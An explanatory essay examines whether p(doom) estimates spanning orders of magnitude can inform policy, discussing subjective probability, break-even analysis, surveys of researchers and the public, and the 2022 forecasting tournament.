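# Are ranges of AI catastrophe probabilities useful when they span orders of magnitude?

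## What a wide range of probabilities is and when it can guide a decision

Many researchers, forecasters and public figures have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe. This estimate is informally called p(doom), and people use the term loosely, for human extinction or a comparable disaster, with or without a set date. Forecasting studies define an AI catastrophe more strictly, as an AI-caused event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Published estimates for outcomes of this sort run from well under 1 percent to over 90 percent, so it is convenient to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

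Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is between 0.1 and 20 percent. The upper figure is 200 times the lower, a little over two orders of magnitude. The minister is considering a bill that would impose costly safety requirements on AI developers, and not acting on it is also a decision. The bill may look like an expensive precaution against a remote event if the probability is 0.1 percent, and too weak if it is 20 percent. Whether the range helps the minister decide depends on where the two figures came from, and on what the bill costs and achieves.

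### What the numbers measure

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, so the adviser's figures are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief held by particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way to measure them, which comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if catastrophe happens.

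Bets on the end of the world are impractical because a winner could hardly spend the money. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for such a bet, whether or not anyone places it.

Some sets of betting prices guarantee a loss. Suppose someone assigns 5 percent to catastrophe by one route, 5 percent to catastrophe by another route that excludes the first, and only 8 percent to catastrophe by either, and trades tickets at matching prices. An opponent can buy a ticket from this person for 8 pence that pays £1 if catastrophe comes by either route, sell them a £1 ticket on each separate route for 5 pence, and keep 2 pence whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and people avoid it by obeying the ordinary rules of probability.

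Those rules exclude very little, however. Bayesians who follow de Finetti add only a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "a permissive epistemology". On this view, two people with the same evidence can start at 0.1 percent and 20 percent, a 200-fold gap, without either making a mistake. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely fixes what a rational person may believe. The strictest of them think it fixes a single number, so they would say that at least one of the two people has misread the evidence.

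### Three things that people call a range

The adviser's phrase "between 0.1 and 20 percent" could describe several different situations. One is a spread, in which the adviser asked several people and reported the lowest and highest answers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a group of concerned participants put it at 25 percent, a ratio of 250. Those two figures don't imply that anyone was unsure. Every sceptic might have been confident that the risk was tiny, and every concerned participant confident that it was large. Neither group would then have agreed that the probability was "somewhere between 0.1 and 25 percent".

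Averaging the answers does not turn a spread into a considered group opinion either, because the average can contradict something everyone agrees on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example. Two people agree that events X and Y are independent, meaning that learning whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. One person gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average for each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both occurring would be 1/4. But the average of their probabilities for both occurring is (1/9 + 4/9) / 2, or 5/18. The averaged opinion therefore treats the events as connected, which both people deny. This matters for AI risk because many estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps, and the people making them have to judge whether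 those steps are independent.

An interval, unlike a spread, is a lower and an upper bound from one person or one model. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, gives an example in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guidance for officials who appraise spending. The number of patients who visit a clinic on a given day has a 90 percent interval of 100 to 140, which means a 90 percent chance that the number falls between those bounds. Someone can check this by counting patients over many days, and the daily count should fall inside the interval about nine times in ten. A spread has no such probability attached, and one more respondent with an extreme estimate will widen it even if nothing about the clinic has changed.

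An interval around the probability of an unrepeated event is harder to interpret than the clinic's. The catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show that its probability had been 4 percent. Such an interval is probably best read as a person's report of how far their estimate might move after more evidence or thought. HM Treasury also warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme consequences, such as a pandemic. An AI catastrophe would also be a tail risk.

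Sometimes the evidence also doesn't support a single number, even for one careful person who has finished thinking. Philosophers and statisticians then represent the person's belief with a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. The standard example is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but any probability of drawing blue from 0 to 2/3 fits what the person knows. Choosing 1/3 for blue would assume something about the mixture that no observation supports.

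Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single probability can explain both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Some experiments find this pattern less common than its fame suggests. Its defenders say it is reasonable to avoid a bet at unknown odds when evidence is thin.

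Defenders of single probabilities argue that a set of probabilities is unnecessary because a person can hold a single number more or less firmly. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin of unknown bias may both deserve a probability of 1/2, but one more toss should barely change the estimate for the first coin and change it considerably for the second. This argument is fair, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer betting on the first coin.

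AI catastrophe is less like the coins than like an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to judge how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. The count of marbles gives us bounds on the probability for the urn, but it is unclear where the bounds should lie for the bag.

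A minister who confuses these situations will draw the wrong inference from the same pair of numbers. If 0.1 to 20 percent is a spread, the minister can usefully ask why the people disagree and whether some of them deserve more trust than others. If it is one analyst's interval, the minister can ask what further work would narrow it. If it is an imprecise probability, only new evidence can produce a best estimate. You also can't tell from the width alone how much evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias can leave a person with a wide range despite a good deal of evidence.

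Uncertainty can come from randomness or from lack of knowledge. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. A person has seen only three of its sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Which side will land face up is random, and studying the die further would not change that. The three hidden sides are already fixed, but the person does not know what is on them. The chance of a star is 1/6 if all three are blank and 4/6 if all three have stars, so ignorance alone produces a fourfold range, which turning the die over would remove. Randomness can dominate in cyber intrusions, which are frequent enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in existential risk from AI, because there is no record of repeated events and because the technology interacts with social and political systems that people understand poorly. If that is right, research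 may narrow the range, and the minister has to weigh the value of learning more against the danger of waiting.

### The break-even probability

A decision does not always require the probability itself. Sometimes it is enough to know whether the probability is above or below a certain point. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, L the loss if catastrophe happens, C the cost of the policy, and r the share of the risk that the policy removes. Without the policy the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls by r × p × L, but society pays C. The two sides balance at the break-even probability:

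p* = C / (r × L)

If a policy costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss, the break-even probability is p* = 1 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent. The policy is worth its cost only if the probability of the loss is higher than that.

A range of 1 to 90 percent settles the choice in favour of the policy, despite its enormous width, because all of it lies above the break-even point of 0.5 percent. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 percent is very narrow but crosses that point, so it does not settle the choice. The minister's range of 0.1 to 20 percent crosses it too. The policy costs 1 unit, and its expected benefit is 0.2 units at the lower end of the range and 40 at the upper end. But the break-even point depends on the policy, not the risk. If the same protection cost 0.1 units, p* would be 0.05 percent, and the minister could approve it without knowing where in the range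 the true probability lies.

Analysts of terrorism have applied this method to real budgets. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, examined the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after the attacks of September 2001. They assumed, generously in their view, that this spending removed 45 percent of the risk, and they calculated its net benefit for annual attack probabilities from 0.1 to 100 percent. For an attack that causes $100 million of damage, the spending loses money across that thousandfold range, because it would have to stop 1,667 such attacks a year to pay for itself. For a nuclear explosion in New York with losses of $5 trillion, a fivefold range is enough to change the answer. The spending loses $53 billion a year if the annual probability is 1 percent and gains $38 billion if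 it is 5 percent, breaking even at about 3.3 percent, or one attack in thirty years. AI catastrophe resembles the nuclear case because the possible loss is very large, so the break-even point can fall among probabilities that informed people hold.

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) later assessed individual measures against a repeat of the 2001 hijackings. They found that secondary barriers for cockpit doors pay off if the annual probability of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5 percent, and that a programme of armed flight-deck officers pays off above 2 percent. The air marshal service would need to face more than two such attacks a year to pay off. An official who knew only that the annual probability was between 3 and 50 percent could still conclude that the barriers and armed officers are worth funding and the air marshals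 are not.

Break-even reasoning is also ordinary administrative practice. Sunstein (2014) describes it as asking how high a regulation's benefits would have to be to justify it. HM Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a change in a key variable would stop an option from being value for money, and requires officials to calculate such values for the option they prefer. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) identifies a blind spot in American cost-benefit analysis, whose techniques suit harms with probabilities that analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence. Break-even analysis is attractive when they cannot, because it requires only a judgement about whether the probability is above or below the break-even point.

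The formula still needs the other three quantities, and for AI they are uncertain too. If the policy in the example might remove anything from 1 to 20 percent of the risk, its break-even probability could be anything from 10 percent down to 0.5 percent. Some people would insist on a much larger value of L for human extinction, which pushes p* towards zero. The formula also assumes that the policy creates no new dangers and that decision-makers should weigh losses by their probability. Rules for choosing among several policies, or for acting when the range of probabilities includes values both above and below p*, raise further difficulties.

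### Two claims about wide ranges

One claim is that an honest range helps people decide, even when it is very wide. Every policy on a catastrophic risk assumes something about how likely the catastrophe is, and that assumption is easier to criticise when it is stated. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took the odds to be favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and tests the general point on 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events by 1,832 people. Replacing the numbers with coarse categories of the kind that intelligence analysts use consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasts were single probabilities for questions that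 judges could later resolve, so the finding supports numbers over words more directly than it supports ranges for a remote catastrophe. The strongest form of the claim adds that a range shows decision-makers which choices are already settled and which depend on a disputed number, whereas a single figure would hide the dispute and giving no figure would leave each official to guess.

The opposing claim, the permissiveness objection, is that a range wide enough to contain every view can justify any policy. A minister who wants the bill can quote 20 percent and one who opposes it can quote 0.1 percent, both citing the same adviser. Neither has to change their mind, and each now has a number to defend their position. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's similar complaint that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". On AI, the computer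 scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that expressing speculation as a number gives it unearned credibility. If they are right, a wide range is worse than an admission of ignorance, because it makes whatever its user had already decided to do look as if it were based on measurement.

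## Published estimates from under 1 percent to over 90 percent

Published estimates come mainly from prominent people, who have given probabilities in interviews and talks, and from surveys of AI specialists and members of the public. The figures from individuals are better known but harder to interpret, because people usually repeat them without saying what question the person was asked.

### Individual estimates

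Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists some of these figures for general readers. Grey and Segerie (2025) list others in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. The table draws on both and adds an unusually low figure that the philosopher David Thorstad gave in 2021.

| Person | Figure | Event | Time limit or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
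| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002 percent | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2070 | Thorstad, 2021 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None given | Axios, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher and Nobel laureate | 10–20 percent | "Doom", undefined | None given | Axios, 2026 |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI | About 20 percent | "Doom", undefined | None given | Axios, 2026 |
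| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher and Turing laureate | 20 percent | Existential risk from AI | No common time limit | Grey and Segerie, 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25 percent | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Axios, 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Over 95 percent | Existential risk from AI | No common time limit | Grey and Segerie, 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.9 or 99.99 percent | "Doom" or existential risk | None in common | Grey and Segerie, 2025; Axios, 2026 |

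The highest figure is about five million times the lowest, but Thorstad and Yampolskiy were answering different questions. Thorstad's estimate covers only the period to 2070. Axios gives no end date for Yampolskiy's, and an estimate without one allows more time for a catastrophe. Definitions of "doom" also vary. Axios points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of similar figures, warns against comparing them directly for the same reasons. It also marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build advanced AI, since their position may constrain what they say.

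Such lists probably contain too few low estimates, because people who are worried about AI seem more willing to give a number than people who are not. Even LeCun's entry is a comparison rather than a probability. The lowest and highest numbers on a list therefore show the range of estimates that public figures have been willing to state, which may differ from the range that informed people believe.

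Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and is "just giving you their gut feeling", which presumably applies to his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent. LeCun, who thinks the danger is far smaller, also calls any estimate a wild guess. A gut feeling can still be a subjective probability in de Finetti's sense, since nobody has to justify a betting price. But the minister cannot check the reasoning behind a gut feeling, and learns little except that somebody who knows the field is worried.

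### Surveys of researchers, safety leaders and an audience

Surveys at least use standard wording. The best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It is now mainly of historical interest, because they answered in 2023, before most of today's widely used AI systems existed. The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The 1,321 people who answered the most general one estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. A smaller group had answered the same question in 2022, with the same median and a mean of 15.7 percent.

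The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, as in the survey. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 5.5 percent. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean suits someone who considers each researcher equally likely to be right and wants to calculate an expected loss. A policy with a break-even probability of 10 percent would be worth adopting based on the mean but not the median. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier poll of Americans with a similar skew, in which the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, while the median was about 15 percent.

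Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the 2023 survey, which only about 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people contacted did. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, gives good reasons to think that such a bias did not produce the 5 percent median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

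This last result addresses the concern about bias. But if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may reflect a habit of choosing small round percentages more than knowledge of AI. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The 5 percent median is reasonable evidence that AI researchers as a group do not dismiss the risk, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

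People who work on existential risk full time give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine gave 70 percent or more.

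Few people who consider the risk negligible would choose this career or be invited to the meeting, so the result is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. An adviser who quoted the median as "a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone" would misreport it.

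The highest survey figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. At the lecture, Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares adapted the general question from the 2023 survey and told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven bands instead of writing a number. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match before and after the event, the median rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band.

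The researchers report these medians as 50 and 70 percent, the midpoints of the bands, which makes the event look more persuasive than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median jumped because a few people near the middle crossed a boundary between wide bands. People who had heard little about the subject moved most, with nine of 15 giving a higher answer afterwards and none a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

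Before any lecture, the three groups' medians are 5 percent, 25 percent and 50 percent. How a person was recruited predicts their answer quite well. If an adviser combined the three groups into one range, its width would partly reflect differences in how the organisers recruited people.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

Published estimates differ partly because forecasters are answering different questions, including about how severe the event would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and experts gave a median of 62 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100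 was 0.38 percent. The 70 percent figure is more than 180 times the 0.38 percent figure, but a newspaper could report either as the chance of an "AI disaster".

The end date of a forecast also matters, though usually less. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent over the next 30 years and thinks it is the same every year, that implies about 7 percent over ten years and 43 percent over 75 years. People with identical views could therefore publish numbers that differ sixfold. Few people think the yearly risk from AI is constant, but the arithmetic shows roughly how much the date can matter. Over very long periods, estimates can be much closer together. The sceptics and concerned participants from the previous section gave estimates that were 250-fold apart for the period to 2100. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential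 risks*, report that the same groups gave 30 and 40 percent for a broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years.

Conditions are easy to lose in quotation. The Harvard question asked for a probability on the assumption that nobody intervenes much in AI development. Converting the answer into an ordinary, unconditional probability takes two more judgements, namely how likely it is that development will go unimpeded and how likely catastrophe is if it does not:

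P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if unimpeded) × P(unimpeded) + P(catastrophe if impeded) × P(impeded)

Suppose an attendee answers 70 percent to the Harvard question, sees a 60 percent chance that development will go unimpeded, and puts the risk at 10 percent if governments or others intervene. This attendee's unconditional probability is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 46 percent. A second attendee agrees about both risks but sees only a 20 percent chance of unimpeded development, which gives 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 22 percent. The first attendee's p(doom) is about twice the second's, even though they disagree only about how likely intervention is.

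The conditional numbers are more useful to the minister. The break-even calculation needs the probability of catastrophe without the policy, and an unconditional estimate already includes the chance that somebody will adopt such a policy. The hopeful attendee's 22 percent is low partly because this person expects governments to act, so the low figure is not a reason to oppose the bill.

Still, a difference in conditions cannot explain most of a gap as large as the one between 70 percent and 0.1 percent. To get from the first estimate to the second in this way alone, a person would have to believe that the chance of unimpeded development is no more than 1 in 700 and that intervention would remove the risk completely, which hardly anyone believes.

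The 2023 survey allows a more direct test of wording, because it randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question lowered the mean from 16.2 to 14.4 percent and left the median at 5 percent. The third question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a mean of 19.4 percent and a median of 10 percent. The averages therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points, while the standard deviation within each group, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was between 22 and 26 points. These figures imply that the choice of question explains less than 1 percent of the variance in the answers. The test covers only three similar wordings, and respondents could still interpret "severe disempowerment" differently, but it suggests that careful wording alone would not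 have led these researchers to agree.

Oddly, the group asked about loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way those advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But one person who held both medians as betting prices would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Perhaps the narrower question drew higher estimates because describing a specific danger makes it easier to imagine.

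Estimates still vary widely when people answer identically worded questions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who saw the general question and found that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The safety leaders answered the same question with the same end date and to some extent shared an outlook, but their highest answer was still 19 times their lowest.

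Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This range is much narrower than that of the human estimates, but it is not better founded. The models were probably trained on the published human estimates, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

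### Percentages, odds and the bottom of the range

Estimates at the low end also vary for a reason that has little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

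The Institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different format. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than the original answer, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 600,000 times lower. Both drops are nearly six orders of magnitude.

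The Institute had respondents give odds instead of percentages and also showed them a list of very unlikely events, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. People often attribute the result to the odds format alone. A percentage scale may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, since everyday percentages mostly concern events like elections and rain. But the list, which includes lightning and presidents, may equally draw them towards odds of one in millions.

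Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up that supports the second explanation. The researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger was unsure whether these people were bad at judging small probabilities or meant that the risk was very low. Either way, they seem to have been ranking AI extinction among unlikely events, so the number they gave depended on the list.

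The same sample of people, asked in two ways within one research project, gave answers that would support opposite decisions about the policy from the previous section. That policy has a break-even probability of 0.5 percent, so it is well worth its cost at 2 percent and a waste of money at 1 in 30 million.

Researchers disagree about whether experts' estimates shift as easily as the public's. The effect is plausibly smaller for experts and superforecasters. Many experts in the tournament had thought about these risks for years, so a list of examples should influence them less than it influences someone new to the question. Superforecasters have practice with probabilities and should know that 2 percent and 1 in 50 are the same. But an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still change a median by a factor of several hundred, and a fall of three orders of magnitude would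 take the experts' 3 percent to 0.003 percent. The tournament's experts also had anchors, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

When Karger spoke in 2024, the Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts raises the same worry about the 2023 survey, that a researcher unused to probabilities might say "5 percent" when 0.01 percent or even 0.000001 percent would better express what they mean. Karger's example of how loosely clever people use such numbers was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

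The experiment casts less doubt on the upper end of the range. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can write 2 percent or 1 in 30 million and feel that either is about right. Yudkowsky could not express his view as a tiny probability in any format. The same is probably true of most of the safety leaders, whose lowest answer was 5 percent and typical answer was one in four.

Researchers can test which format works better for small probabilities by asking people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, and comparing the answers with the records. Karger described a project of this kind in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others. At that point the project had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and he did not know whether the result would hold up.

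## The 2022 tournament that did not bring forecasters together

Most of the people who gave the estimates in the previous section answered alone, and many probably did so quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Forecasters were given identical, carefully defined questions and about four months to argue over them, and were paid for doing it well. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had hoped people would agree more once they had thought about these topics together. Their views hardly moved closer, which makes haste and loose wording less convincing explanations for the remaining gap.

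### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, 169 people took part, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on questions such as who will win a foreign election. The experts came from all the fields the tournament covered, and only about 30 of them were AI experts.

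Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed out because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which probably removed some very low estimates.

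Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

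Everyone answered the main questions about existential risk, which had end dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. The organisers had spent about six months writing definitions, because they had found earlier forecasts of AI risk that covered everything from mild annoyance to extinction.

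Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The Institute also set aside money to pay people in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-term forecasts, but questions about 2100 needed a different arrangement.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For short-term questions the Institute used a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards people most when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

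q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the last term, so the best report is p = q.

A promise to pay in 2100 would motivate few participants, since most will not live to collect. Even with immediate payment, the Brier score would be a weak incentive for accuracy about very unlikely events. Suppose the worst possible score costs a forecaster £100. One who believes the risk is 0.38 percent but reports 3 percent expects to lose only about 7 pence more than by reporting honestly, although the two numbers could lead a government to opposite decisions.

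Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed avoiding the wait by paying people for predicting what other forecasters will say, which organisers can check within days. If both sides are good forecasters who cannot communicate, and each expects the other to study the question and answer honestly, each side's best prediction of the other's answer is its own honest estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point in this game, meaning an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

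However, honesty is not the only stable outcome. If forecasters all expect each other to write 50 percent without thinking, each scores best by writing 50 percent too. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge this problem and say organisers must choose ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They describe reciprocal scores as a "silver standard", useful where nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome.

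The evidence for the method comes from questions with known answers. Karger and his co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three roughly equal groups. One received no reward for accuracy, one was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one was paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts accurately. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first group. That is encouraging, but superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions, so predicting their forecasts was a good way to be accurate. Nobody knows whether superforecasters or AI experts are accurate about 2100, and if they are wrong, someone who predicts their forecasts perfectly will be wrong too.

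Participants answered each long-term question with their own belief and with predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger explained that only the predictions about other people earned rewards, although Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, calls the long-term forecasts "incentivized". The headline figures are mainly participants' own beliefs, which earned no direct reward.

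### The AI forecasts and their spread

The medians for AI were as follows. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent |
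| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, so the groups disagreed more about the near future than the familiar 2100 figures suggest, at least in relative terms.

Individuals disagreed far more than the medians suggest. In the answers the Institute published, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude. More than a tenth of superforecasters gave a probability below 0.00002 percent, Thorstad's estimate for 2070, which looked so extreme in the previous section. On a logarithmic scale, most AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 0.1 percent and near-certainty, with two far below the rest.

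Outliers don't account for all of this spread. A quarter of answers lie below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one, so extreme answers have little effect on the gap between the two. Superforecasters still differed by several orders of magnitude, whether measured by the gap between the logarithms of the quartiles or by the standard deviation of the logarithms of their answers.

Some participants answered exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so an analyst has to substitute a small positive number, such as one in a quadrillion, to show these answers on a logarithmic chart. Leaving them out of the standard deviation understates how much the group disagreed. Medians and quartiles can include the zeros unchanged because they depend only on the order of the answers. Taken literally, an answer of zero commits a person to giving away tickets that pay any sum if AI causes extinction,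 but many of these participants may just have rounded down.

A single zero can greatly change a pooled forecast. Suppose five people answer 0, 0.1, 0.4, 3 and 20 percent. Their median is 0.4 percent and their arithmetic mean is 4.7 percent, but their geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is zero. If an analyst replaces the zero with one in a billion, the geometric mean becomes 0.05 percent, and with one in a quadrillion it becomes 0.003 percent. The result then depends more on the analyst's arbitrary choice than on the other four answers.

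A spread of 11 orders of magnitude makes the practical disagreement look worse than it is, because most of the spread is between very small probabilities. The policy from the first section is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.5 percent. Two superforecasters who answer one in a million and one in a trillion differ by six orders of magnitude, but both should reject the policy. An adviser would help the minister more by reporting how many people in each group gave an estimate above 0.5 percent than by reporting the spread.

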